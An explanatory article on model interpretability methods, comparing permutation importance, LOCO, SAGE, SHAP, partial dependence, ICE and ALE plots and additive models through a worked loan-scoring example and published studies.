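Permutation importance and LOCO rank loan term and employment type first, mean absolute SHAP ranks debt first, and SAGE gives all three almost identical scores.

Permutation importance is computed here on the classifier's decision, and mean absolute SHAP on its score. The two measures also count the interaction between term and employment differently. Computing both measures on both outputs separates these two causes of disagreement. Permutation importance on the score uses the scores themselves as labels and squared error as the loss.

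| Measure and output | Debt | Past bankruptcy | Loan term | Employment type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, decision | 0.218 | 0.026 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Permutation, score | 1.33 | 0.63 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, decision | 0.218 | 0.026 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, score | 0.667 | 0.157 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top-ranked feature stays the same when only the output changes, but it depends on how the measure treats the interaction. Shuffling either the term or the employment type destroys the whole interaction, so permutation importance attributes the full loss to each, while SHAP values split it equally between them. When the output is the decision, the two measures give identical scores for debt and bankruptcy and differ by a factor of two for the other features.

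Bankruptcy's importance does depend on which output is explained. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 24% of debt's for the score but only 12% for the decision, because the decision doesn't depend on how far a bankruptcy takes the score past the threshold.

In other models, the choice of output can matter more. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) simulated a million cases for a model with two independent features, one with five times as much effect on the log-odds as the other. The ratio of the features' global SHAP importances was 5 for the log-odds, 6.4 for the probability and 6.3 for the decision. A feature's spread matters more for decisions. In their example, one feature varies widely and the other hardly at all, so knowing that the first is slightly favourable makes acceptance almost certain, while knowing the same about the second leaves it in doubt.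 They recommend explaining whichever output the bank uses.

### What correlated features do to the scores

The loan features are independent, so none of these differences come from correlation. With correlated features, the scores diverge further.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, use an example with two features whose correlation is 0.6, where the outcome depends only on the first. If both features have a normal distribution with variance 1, and both the outcome and the model are simply x₁, the scores work out as follows, with squared error as the loss:

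| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.64 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.68 | 0.24 |

As in the earlier example of two equal inputs, only conditional replacement gives credit to the feature that the model never uses.

LOCO correctly gives x₂ a score of zero, but it also lowers the score of x₁ when the two features are correlated. With no correlation, x₁ would score 1. At a correlation of 0.6 it scores 0.64, and at 0.99 only 0.02, because the model refitted without x₁ can reconstruct almost all of it from x₂. Some statisticians call this a distortion. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that it depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area give overlapping information about its price. Lowering both scores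 is right for someone who wants to know what each feature adds to the other, but not for someone who wants to know which features are useful predictors.

A duplicate column shows how much this can matter. Suppose the bank records debt twice and the model uses half of each copy, so that the model's outputs and the bank's decisions stay the same. LOCO then gives both copies zero, since either can replace the other. Shuffling one copy lowers accuracy by 10.9 points instead of 21.8. Each copy's mean absolute SHAP is 0.333, which puts debt behind loan term and employment type.

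Permutation importance can also assign importance to features that are unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove this with two identical, irrelevant features and a model that predicts x₁ − x₂. On real cases the difference is always zero, so the features don't affect the predictions. Shuffling x₁ makes the two features differ and raises the squared error from 1 to 3, which gives x₁ an importance of 2. In their simulation, a linear model trained on two nearly identical irrelevant features included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, and both features appeared important.

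Ewald and colleagues conclude that permutation importance can't show whether a feature adds information beyond the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues disagree. They propose, as a minimal requirement for any importance measure, that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features. By their proofs, permutation importance, LOCO and marginal SAGE meet this requirement, while conditional SAGE does not. They argue that an ideal model would not use a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling it would have no effect.

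The two groups mostly describe different things. Reyero Lobo and colleagues define importance for the best possible predictor and assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out the x₁ − x₂ example. Ewald and colleagues allow for a trained model, which may contain useless terms that cancel out. Reyero Lobo and colleagues have evidence that good models often come close to the best possible predictor. On a dataset of daily bicycle rentals, both permutation importance and LOCO assigned zero importance to the year with several types of model. But a bank explaining its own classifier can't assume that the classifier is the best possible one.

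Ewald and colleagues had used the same rental data to show how confusing it can be to compare two importance rankings. For a random forest that explained 90% of the variance, the top six features by permutation importance and by LOCO had only four in common, and those four were in a different order.

One way to avoid impossible combinations is to shuffle a feature only among cases that are similar in their other features. With this conditional version of permutation importance, a nonzero score does show that the feature adds information beyond the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, for squared error and an ideal model, this score is twice the LOCO score. In the two-feature example, it would be 1.28 for x₁. The two methods therefore measure the same thing, although only LOCO retrains the model. In the researchers' experiments, the scores that required retraining varied more from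 run to run.

### A SHAP value of zero for a feature that matters

People often use mean absolute SHAP to decide which features to drop. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that dropping a feature can be unsafe even when its score is exactly zero. In the paper's example, all the data lie on a ring in the plane of two features. The model's output on the ring depends on both features, but the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

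Marginal replacement creates points off the ring, and the model's outputs at those points affect the SHAP values for points on the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used linear programming to choose off-ring outputs that cancel the first feature's contribution.

A grid of nine points shows how the cancellation works. Suppose real cases occur equally often at the four points marked with an asterisk and nowhere else, and the model computes x₁ × (1 − 4x₂²).

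| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | 3 | −1* | 3 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0* | 0 | 0* |
| x₁ = +1 | −3 | 1* | −3 |

For every real case, the output equals x₁. In the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the output is 1 and the baseline is 0. If x₁ comes first, the unknown x₂ is 0 half the time, which gives an output of 1, and ±1 the other half, which gives −3. The estimate therefore falls to −1, and x₁ contributes −1. If x₂ comes first, the estimate stays at 0, and x₁ then contributes +1. These two contributions average to zero. The same happens for the other real cases, so x₁ has a mean absolute SHAP of zero and x₂ gets all the credit, even though the output equals x₁.

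The remedy is to compute SHAP values for points outside the real data too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as every combination of the features' individual values, which here means all nine points. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model doesn't depend on that feature there. In practice, the user shuffles each column of the data independently, computes SHAP values for the scrambled cases, and averages their absolute values. In the grid example, a quarter of the scrambled cases fall on the corners, where the SHAP value of x₁ is +2 or −2. The mean absolute value therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, which shows that the model depends on x₁.

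A small but nonzero score gives a weaker guarantee. If the model has d features and its output lies between 0 and 1, and a feature's scrambled score is at most ε, then the mean squared difference between the model and some function that ignores that feature is less than d²ε. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, the most common method for estimating SHAP values, even when its estimates are inaccurate.

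The guarantee is very loose. For the loan decisions, bankruptcy has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.026, so with four features the bound is 0.42. But always predicting 0.5 would guarantee a difference of at most 0.25, and the best function that ignores bankruptcy is off by only 0.013. The bound also limits only the average error over scrambled cases, so the error on real cases could be larger when the features are strongly related.

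Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately constructed their ring example, and they don't estimate how often trained models behave this way. They found that scientists mostly use mean absolute SHAP to choose features for further study and are cautious about discarding any. They recommend other methods for choosing which features to drop, and offer their remedy for people who already use SHAP for this. The remedy takes only a few lines of code. It would change nothing in the loan model, because the features there are already independent.

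### How certain is a ranking?

A global score can change with the cases used to compute it, with the random choices made in training, and with the choice among models that predict equally well. Ewald and colleagues review ways to measure this uncertainty:

- For permutation importance, researchers can retrain the model on many resampled datasets and compute a confidence interval. The interval needs a correction, because the resampled datasets overlap.
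- For LOCO, they can compare the two models' losses case by case on held-out data and apply a standard statistical test.
- For almost any score, they can shuffle the labels, retrain, and see how large the scores get by chance.
- They can also compute a feature's importance in many models that predict about equally well, and report the range.

Testing many features also raises the chance that a useless one will pass, so the tests need a further correction. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test of whether a feature's permutation importance is zero. An ordinary t-test gives too many false positives, especially when features are strongly correlated.

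When several models disagree, Paillard and colleagues found that it is better to average their predictions and compute importance scores for the combined model than to compute each model's scores and average those. LOCO compares two trained models, which usually fall short of the best possible predictor by different amounts, and that difference becomes part of the importance score. Averaging predictions makes the models themselves better, while averaging scores reduces random noise but leaves this error in place.

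For LOCO with squared error, they calculate that, apart from sampling noise, combining B models gives ρ + (1 − ρ)/B times the error of averaging the scores, where ρ is the correlation between the models' outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error is 55% as large. If the models are nearly identical, combining them hardly reduces the error.

On three artificial problems where the correct importances could be calculated, combining the models made LOCO scores more accurate and better at separating relevant from irrelevant features. SAGE scores also improved. Permutation importance gained little, because the same model appears on both sides of the subtraction and most of its error cancels.

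Paillard and colleagues then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Ten models combined explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for single models. The combined model more clearly identified two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, as important. When the researchers averaged the scores of separate models instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped with zero. Nobody knows the correct ranking for these data, so this is weaker evidence than the results on artificial problems. The method also suits scientists better than banks, because a scientist studying body mass index can use whichever model predicts best, while a bank that has to explain its classifier can't substitute the average of ten others.

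Even a precise ranking by mean absolute SHAP doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, propose reporting that direction alongside the ranking. Their method selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP, rescales all variables to the same spread, and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from those features. The table gives each feature's importance, its regression coefficient and a confidence interval. It also reports fidelity, the share of the output's variance that the regression reproduces, and stability, a measure of how much the coefficients change when the cases are resampled.

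For the loan score, with all four features and the exact population, the main columns would be:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.667 | +0.58 |
| Loan term | 0.5 | 0 |
| Employment type | 0.5 | 0 |
| Past bankruptcy | 0.157 | +0.40 |

Loan term and employment type have coefficients of zero because neither has an overall direction. The fidelity is 0.50 because the regression misses half of what the model does, which here is the interaction. A table limited to the top three features would leave out bankruptcy, and two of its three coefficients would be zero.

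Kim and colleagues tested the table on random forests trained on seven real datasets. For power plant output, every selected feature had a clear direction and the fidelity was 0.98. For bicycle rentals, 36% of the selected features had a confidence interval that included zero, and the fidelity was 0.40. High fidelity didn't guarantee stable coefficients. For California house prices, the fidelity was 0.78, but the coefficients were the least stable of the seven datasets.

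The table is designed for models that predict a quantity, so applying it to a classifier means explaining the score or the probability. The confidence intervals assume the selected features and the trained model are fixed, so they don't cover the chance that a different sample would have put other features in the table or that a retrained model would have behaved differently.

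## Which values of a feature push a prediction toward a class?

The φ-Table gives each feature one overall direction, but a feature can have a strong effect over part of its range and none elsewhere. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that importance scores also don't show the values at which a feature becomes influential. A plot of the model's output against the feature's value can show this.

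### Partial dependence

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. The bank can draw one for debt as follows:

1. Set debt to low for every applicant and leave their other features alone.
2. Run the model on the altered applicants and average its outputs.
3. Repeat for middling and high debt, and plot the three averages.

In symbols, the height of the curve for feature j at the value x is

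PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

where n is the number of cases and xᵢ,₋ⱼ is everything about case i except feature j. This is marginal replacement of all features but one. The height at low debt, −1.42, is therefore the same as the bank's estimate for P when it knew only P's debt.

The output can be the score, the probability or the decision. When the output is the decision, the average is the share of applicants the bank would refuse.

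| Value | Average score | Average probability of default | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | −1.42 | 24% | 2% |
| Middling debt | −0.42 | 41% | 51% |
| High debt | +0.58 | 61% | 51% |
| No bankruptcy | −0.50 | 41% | 33.3% |
| Past bankruptcy | +3.50 | 94% | 100% |
| Short or long loan | −0.42 | 42% | 34.7% |
| Salaried or self-employed | −0.42 | 42% | 34.7% |
| All applicants | −0.42 | 42% | 34.7% |

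Applicants with medium debt have the same average score as applicants overall, but medium debt raises the refusal rate from 34.7% to 51%, as much as high debt does.

The threshold causes this. The permutation scores showed that debt affects the decision only for the 49% of applicants who have no bankruptcy and t × e = +1. These applicants score −0.5 at low debt, 0.5 at middling debt and 1.5 at high debt, so only the step from low to middling debt takes them over the threshold.

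If the bank raised its threshold to 1, it would refuse 2% of applicants with moderate debt and 51% of those with high debt, compared with 18.3% overall. Moderate debt would then push toward approval, even though no applicant's score had changed.

### From a curve to a statement about values

A claim based on the debt curve, such as "debt above this point pushes toward refusal", needs to specify a class and a baseline.

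A feature's curve can look quite different from one class to another. With two classes, the log-odds curve for repayment is the curve for default turned upside down. With three or more, a value that makes one class more likely may also make a second more likely and a third less likely. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, therefore first choose a class k, then explain either its probability or its log-odds against all the other classes combined.

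The baseline decides where "this point" is. Suppose the bank's formula also accepted debt values between −1 and +1, with the population of applicants unchanged. There would be at least four reasonable answers:

| Comparison | Debt pushes toward default or refusal above |
|---|---|
| Score at low debt | −1 |
| Overall refusal rate, 34.7% | −0.5 |
| Average score, −0.42 | 0 |
| Threshold, a score of 0 | 0.42 |

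The refusal rate jumps from 2% to 51% at −0.5 because applicants with no bankruptcy and t × e = +1 cross the threshold there. A complete statement would be "compared with the average applicant, debt above 0 raises the model's log-odds of default". This is longer than most captions, but readers need the comparison to know which of the four points the statement refers to.

### When the average is flat

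The average score is −0.42 at both values of loan term, and the refusal rate is also the same at both. The model appears to ignore loan term if we look only at the partial dependence plot.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots to deal with this problem. An ICE curve varies one feature for one case and holds that case's other features fixed:

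ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

The plot shows many such curves together, and their average is the partial dependence curve. From a short loan to a long one, Q's curve rises from −0.5 to 1.5 and P's falls from 3.5 to 1.5. The curve rises by 2 points for every self-employed applicant and falls by 2 for every salaried one. Dividing these 2 points by the score's full range of 8 gives the earlier contextual importance of 0.25. The curves also show that the bank would approve Q for a short loan but refuse P a loan of either length.

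In one simulation, Goldstein and colleagues generated data in which a feature's slope was +5 or −5, depending on the sign of another feature. The partial dependence curve of a model trained on 1,000 cases was nearly flat, while the ICE curves clearly rose or fell.

They found a similar pattern in a clinical trial of treatments for depression. The model predicted the severity of symptoms after 15 weeks for 156 patients, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the prediction. For individual patients, switching treatments changed the predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. A 3-point change is clinically important. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. These are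 only the model's predictions, so a doctor would need more evidence before choosing a treatment based on marital status.

A flat average curve can hide a feature's effect, even with current models. In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) simulated an outcome equal to x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃), plus noise, with independent features. The average of 1 + x₃ is zero, so the partial dependence on x₁ is zero at every value of x₁. They trained several types of model on 100,000 cases, and all of them gave nearly flat curves for x₁. But when x₂ = −1, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 lowers the true outcome by 4 if x₃ = 0 and raises it by 4 if x₃ = −2.

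### Reading many curves at once

An ICE plot of a large dataset can be a tangle. For loan term, even the small loan model has 12 distinct curves, one for each combination of debt, bankruptcy and employment type, and they cross in pairs. Goldstein and colleagues offer several ways to make such plots easier to read:

- Centred ICE subtracts each curve's value at a chosen point, usually the lowest value of the feature, so that all curves start at 0. The 12 curves for loan term collapse into two, one ending at +2 and the other at −2.
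- Derivative ICE plots the slopes of the curves. Without an interaction, all the slopes at a given value are equal. Their standard deviation is 0 for debt and 1 for loan term.
- Colouring each curve by a second feature can show what separates the rising curves from the falling ones. Here, employment type would separate them perfectly.

Colouring the curves works less well when several features are involved. In Liu and Hiabu's example, the ICE curves for x₁ are parabolas that open upward or downward depending on the sign of x₂ × (1 + x₃). Colouring them by x₂ wouldn't help, because 1 + x₃ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Colouring them by whether x₃ is above −1 would sort about three quarters of them correctly, since x₂ is negative about three quarters of the time. Two-feature partial dependence plots have the same limitation. The plot for x₁ and x₂ is flat everywhere, and only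 the plot for x₁ and x₃ shows that x₁ has an effect.

Liu and Hiabu propose a new kind of model, built from products whose positive and negative parts can be plotted separately. For an existing model, one can instead divide the cases into groups whose curves have similar shapes and average the curves within each group.

A simpler precaution is to compute a number that warns when a flat curve is misleading. Zhu and Apley compare a feature's main effect with its total effect, which includes interactions. When features are independent, the standard formulas are

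main = Var(E[f(X) | Xⱼ]) and total = E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)]

The main effect is the variance of the partial dependence curve. The total effect is how much the output varies, on average, when only feature j changes. For debt, both are 0.67. For loan term, the main effect is 0 and the total effect is 1, so the flat curve doesn't show loan term's effect on the output.

Differences between ICE curves can also come from noise that the model has fitted. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for this. The analyst fits the data with a model that allows no interaction between the feature and the others, creates 19 artificial datasets from it by reshuffling the errors, and retrains the original model on each. The analyst then shows a viewer the real ICE plot mixed in with the 19 artificial ones. If the viewer picks out the real plot, that is evidence of an interaction at the 5% level, because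 a random guess would succeed one time in 20. The real plot was easy to spot in the depression trial but much harder to pick out for acidity in a model of white wine quality.

### Correlated features

Partial dependence and ICE both vary one feature across its whole range while holding the other features fixed. If the features are correlated, this creates cases such as a school leaver whose graduation date is earlier than their birth date.

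Apley and Zhu (2016) show in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* how correlated features can distort a partial dependence curve. They generated 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were almost equal, ranging from about 0 to 1, with an outcome of x₁ + x₂², and fitted a decision tree. To find the partial dependence at x₁ = 0.2, the method sets x₁ to 0.2 in every case, even those where x₂ is 0.9. The tree had no training data near that combination, and its predictions there happened to be far too high, so the curve was too high at the low end of x₁.

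Averaging only over real cases with x₁ near 0.2 avoids the problem but attributes the effects of both features to x₁. Cases with a higher x₁ also have a higher x₂, so the resulting curve is roughly x₁ + x₁².

Marking each case's actual value with a dot on its ICE curve can at least show which parts of the curve are far from any data. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a classifier trained to predict diabetes in 332 people. The average predicted log-odds of diabetes rose with the thickness of the skin fold on the upper arm. Some individual curves stayed flat and others rose steeply. The steepest mostly belonged to younger people, and the dots showed that the model was extrapolating for them. A statement such as "a thick skin fold pushes strongly toward diabetes in the young" would therefore rest on predictions for people who weren't in the data.

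### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), moves each case only a short distance:

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals, usually with the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model twice, with the feature set to the upper edge and then to the lower edge. Take the difference.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
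4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

Before the shift in step 5, the height of the curve is

gⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) ]

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to and including the one that contains x, and the inner sum runs over the nₖ cases in interval k, which has edges zₖ₋₁ and zₖ.

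Each difference compares a case with a slightly altered copy of itself, so whatever the other features add to the prediction cancels out. With f = x₁ + x₂², the difference is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁. Adding up these differences correctly gives a straight line for x₁.

For the decision tree, the ALE curves were close to the true effects. Apley and Zhu then added noise to the outcome and trained 50 neural networks on fresh samples. ALE was accurate every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too far off to be useful. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, repeated this simulation and got the same result. They also plotted two of the networks, which matched the true function where there were data but not elsewhere. Two models can therefore make almost the same predictions for every real case and still have different partial dependence curves.

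The choice of method can even reverse which values appear to push a prediction up. Apley and Zhu trained a neural network on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with features that included the actual temperature and the "feels like" temperature. The network's partial dependence curve showed predicted rentals rising with the "feels like" temperature even beyond 40 °C, while its ALE curve showed them rising until about 26 °C and then falling. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve partly because it agrees with common sense, but this is a weak argument on its own, since a model can learn an implausible relationship. The stronger argument is that the partial dependence curve uses unrealistic combinations, such as a January hour that feels like 40 °C.

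ALE is also faster than partial dependence. It runs the model twice per case, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence runs it once per case for every point on the curve. With 100 intervals or points, the rental curves took less than a second with ALE and about five seconds with partial dependence. Plots of two features at once took less than a second with ALE and about eight minutes with partial dependence.

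### What ALE costs

The analyst has to choose the intervals. Intervals that are too wide move cases a long way and bring back the unrealistic inputs, while intervals that are too narrow contain few cases and make the averages noisy. Giving each interval the same number of cases keeps the averages steady, but the intervals become wide where data are sparse, so the curve is least reliable at rare values. In the rental data, 100 intervals left about 174 hours in each. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based method for predicting several types of outcome, uses 20 intervals for each continuous feature. The curve in that paper is centred, so its height is the feature's contribution to the log of the predicted relative risk, compared with the average.

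Features with unordered categories need an extra choice. ALE takes differences between neighbouring values, so the analyst must first decide which categories are neighbours.

The curve joins many short steps, each measured on different cases, so it doesn't show what would happen to one person whose value moved across the whole range. Apley and Zhu say reading it that way is wrong even when the features don't interact in the model, because the move would take the person far outside the data.

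ALE doesn't solve the problem of flat averages. For loan term, it averages differences of +2 and −2 and produces the same flat line as partial dependence. In general, the two methods give the same curve for independent features, apart from a vertical shift.

When features are correlated and interact, it is unclear what a partial dependence or ALE curve should look like. Apley and Zhu use the example x₁ × x₂, where both features have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, while the ALE curve is ½ρ(x₁² − 1), which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. The U shape makes some sense, because cases with a high x₁ then tend to have a high x₂, so raising x₁ raises the output. But Apley and Zhu advise against reading either curve without also plotting the interaction.

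### SHAP dependence plots

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, proposed an alternative that uses local attributions. A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis:

(xᵢⱼ, φⱼ(xᵢ)) for i = 1, …, n

If two cases have the same value of the feature but different SHAP values, the feature interacts with at least one other. The vertical spread of the dots shows these interactions, which a single curve would average away. Colouring the dots by a second feature can help identify the interacting feature.

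Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the risk of death using data on 9,932 people from an American health survey, who were followed for up to 20 years. High systolic blood pressure raised the predicted risk a lot for a minority of people, but hardly anyone's blood pressure lowered it much. The same high reading raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older people. When the researchers removed interaction effects from the SHAP values for blood pressure, people with the same reading had almost the same value.

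In the loan model, the dots for debt and bankruptcy have no vertical spread. For loan term there are two clusters at each value:

| Employment type | SHAP value of a short loan | SHAP value of a long loan | Actual change in score from short to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Self-employed | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

The plot shows the opposite effects that partial dependence averages out. But the dots are only 1 point apart while the score changes by 2, because SHAP assigns half the interaction to employment type. ICE curves are better for seeing how much a change of value would alter the score.

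The halving can also hide an effect. Liu and Hiabu note that a feature's main effect and its share of an interaction can cancel in its SHAP value. Suppose the bank added 0.5t to its formula. The SHAP value of the loan term would then be 0 for every salaried applicant, even though going from a short loan to a long one would lower the applicant's score by 1.

Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend partial dependence over SHAP for showing the general relationship between a feature and the predicted risk. When the features are independent, the average height of the dots in a SHAP plot at each feature value equals the partial dependence curve minus the average prediction. Both plots then show the same general relationship, and the SHAP plot also shows how much the dots vary around it. With real data, as Asashiba and colleagues point out, analysts have to smooth the dots to estimate that average.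 SHAP values based on marginal replacement use the same kind of unrealistic inputs as partial dependence.

### Searching for informative ranges

With all these plots, the reader has to find the important range by eye. *Feature range analysis* (Khasidashvili and Norman, 2021) describes an algorithm that searches for ranges that single out the positive cases, or a group of positive cases with the same underlying cause. A range can be an interval of a numerical feature, one level of a categorical feature, or a combination of several of these. Intel has used the method to trace faults in the design and manufacture of chips.

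*Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques* (2022) describes an algorithm that treats each candidate range as a simple classifier, which predicts "positive" for every case inside the range and "negative" for every case outside it. Any standard measure of a classifier's quality can then be used to rank the ranges.

The bank could run such a search on its own decisions, with refusals as the positive cases. The range "at least middling debt" contains 98% of refused applicants and 50% of approved ones. "Long loan" contains half of each group, so it does not distinguish them by itself. But the combination "long loan, self-employed and at least middling debt" contains 48% of refused applicants and no approved ones. The matching combination for short loans and salaried applicants contains another 48%. These two combinations describe the interaction that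 the average curves for loan term and employment type do not show at all, and they are easier to read than 12 crossing curves.

Some classifiers, such as Tsetlin machines, learn ranges like these as part of their rules, and additive models learn a curve for each feature, called a shape function. For other models, the analyst has to search for the ranges or plot each feature's effect after training.

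### Typical ranges and influential ranges

Khasidashvili and Norman's algorithm finds ranges that are typical of a class in the data, but such a range may not influence the model. Partial dependence, ICE and ALE instead find values that change the model's output.

Suppose the bank also records how many credit cards each applicant has, and everyone with at least middling debt has more than three while everyone else has three or fewer. The model doesn't use the number of cards, but a search for ranges would still rate "more than three cards" exactly as highly as "at least middling debt".

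| Range | Share of refused applicants inside it | Refusal rate inside it | Effect on the score of moving into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least middling debt | 98% | 51% | +1 or +2 |
| More than three cards | 98% | 51% | 0 |
| Past bankruptcy | 6% | 100% | +4 |
| Long loan | 50% | 34.7% | +2 or −2 |

Every ICE curve for the number of cards would be flat, so an applicant who cancelled a few cards would get the same decision as before.

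Bankruptcy, by contrast, raises the score more than anything else in the model, but 94% of refused applicants have never been bankrupt, because bankruptcy is rare. A description of the typical refused applicant would therefore include a clean record, even though that lowers the score.

Running the search on the model's decisions instead of the original labels, as in the loan example, shows which applicants the model refuses. This is useful for describing groups or looking for faults, but it doesn't show whether a value in the range contributes to the refusal. Testing that still requires changing the value and running the model again.

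## Can a model's own structure supply all three explanations?

In an additive model, nobody has to change a value and run the model again to learn what the value does, because the effect is already in the formula:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a shape function, a curve that converts one feature's value into an amount added to the score, and β₀ is a constant. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

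One such curve contains all three kinds of explanation. Its height at each value shows whether that value pushes the score up or down. Its height at one applicant's value is a local attribution for that applicant. Its average absolute height over all applicants is a global importance score.

The curves first have to be centred so that each averages zero over the data. Otherwise someone could add 5 to one curve, subtract 5 from another, and get different explanations for the same predictions. After centring, β₀ is the average score.

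The bank's formula is additive except for t × e. Additive models can include a few terms like this, each depending on two features, and a heat map can display them. Centring the loan formula gives a constant of −0.42 and three terms:

| Term | Height | P | Q | Average absolute height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −1 (low), 0 (middling), +1 (high) | −1 | +1 | 0.667 |
| Past bankruptcy | −0.08 (no), +3.92 (yes) | +3.92 | −0.08 | 0.157 |
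| Loan term with employment type | −1 or +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The numbers for debt and bankruptcy equal their SHAP values. The interaction has its own row, so it doesn't have to be split between two features, and it ranks first.

These numbers explain the score, not the decision. Middling debt, for example, has a height of 0 although it makes refusal more likely. Adding up one applicant's heights shows whether the score is above the threshold, but no single curve shows how often a value changes the outcome.

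### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The best-known additive model for this purpose is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software. It builds its curves from thousands of very small decision trees:

1. Start with the same score for every case, the log-odds of the class in the training data.
2. Fit a small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to the score.
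3. Do the same with the second feature, then the third, and so on through all of them.
4. Repeat the whole cycle up to several thousand times.
5. Add together all the trees that used the same feature. Their sum is that feature's shape function.
6. Look for pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors, and train terms for the best pairs in the same way.

Because each step is so small, the order of the features makes little difference. The finished curves are step functions, so the model predicts by looking up one number per term and adding them. On the five datasets that Nori and colleagues tested, the model was about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many larger trees.

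### Why the curves match SHAP values

Suppose a model has only single-feature terms, all centred, and marginal replacement fills in the unknown features. The estimate when the bank knows the features in S is

v(S) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), summed over the features in S

The unknown features contribute their average heights, which are all zero. Learning feature i therefore changes the estimate by fᵢ(xᵢ), no matter which other features the bank already knows. The change is the same in whatever order the bank learns the features, so the SHAP value is also fᵢ(xᵢ).

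This argument requires marginal replacement but not independent features. With conditional replacement, learning one feature changes the expected heights of any others related to it. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2026) explains this correspondence using a 2023 theorem by Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg. The theorem also covers models with pair terms, whose heights match Shapley values computed for pairs of features. Ordinary SHAP values split each pair term between its two features.

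But pair terms also make the curves ambiguous. The bank could store t × e as three centred terms: −t for the loan term, −e for employment type, and (t + 1)(e + 1) − 1 for the pair. These add up to t × e, so every prediction stays the same. The curve for loan term would fall by 2 from a short loan to a long one, wrongly suggesting that long loans make default less likely for everyone. Loan term's global importance would rise from 0 to 1, while its SHAP values wouldn't change.

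Krúpová and colleagues warn that this ambiguity limits how far a reader can interpret the curves. They point to a remedy called purification, which moves everything that depends on only one feature out of the pair term and into that feature's own curve. For the loan model, this restores the flat curves for loan term and employment type.

### The pneumonia model and its asthma curve

The most famous use of an additive model's curves concerns the asthma pattern that hospitals' treatment had created. In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above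 a random patient who survived.)

A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, found that asthma lowered the risk of death, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they couldn't tell what similar problems the networks had, so they chose logistic regression.

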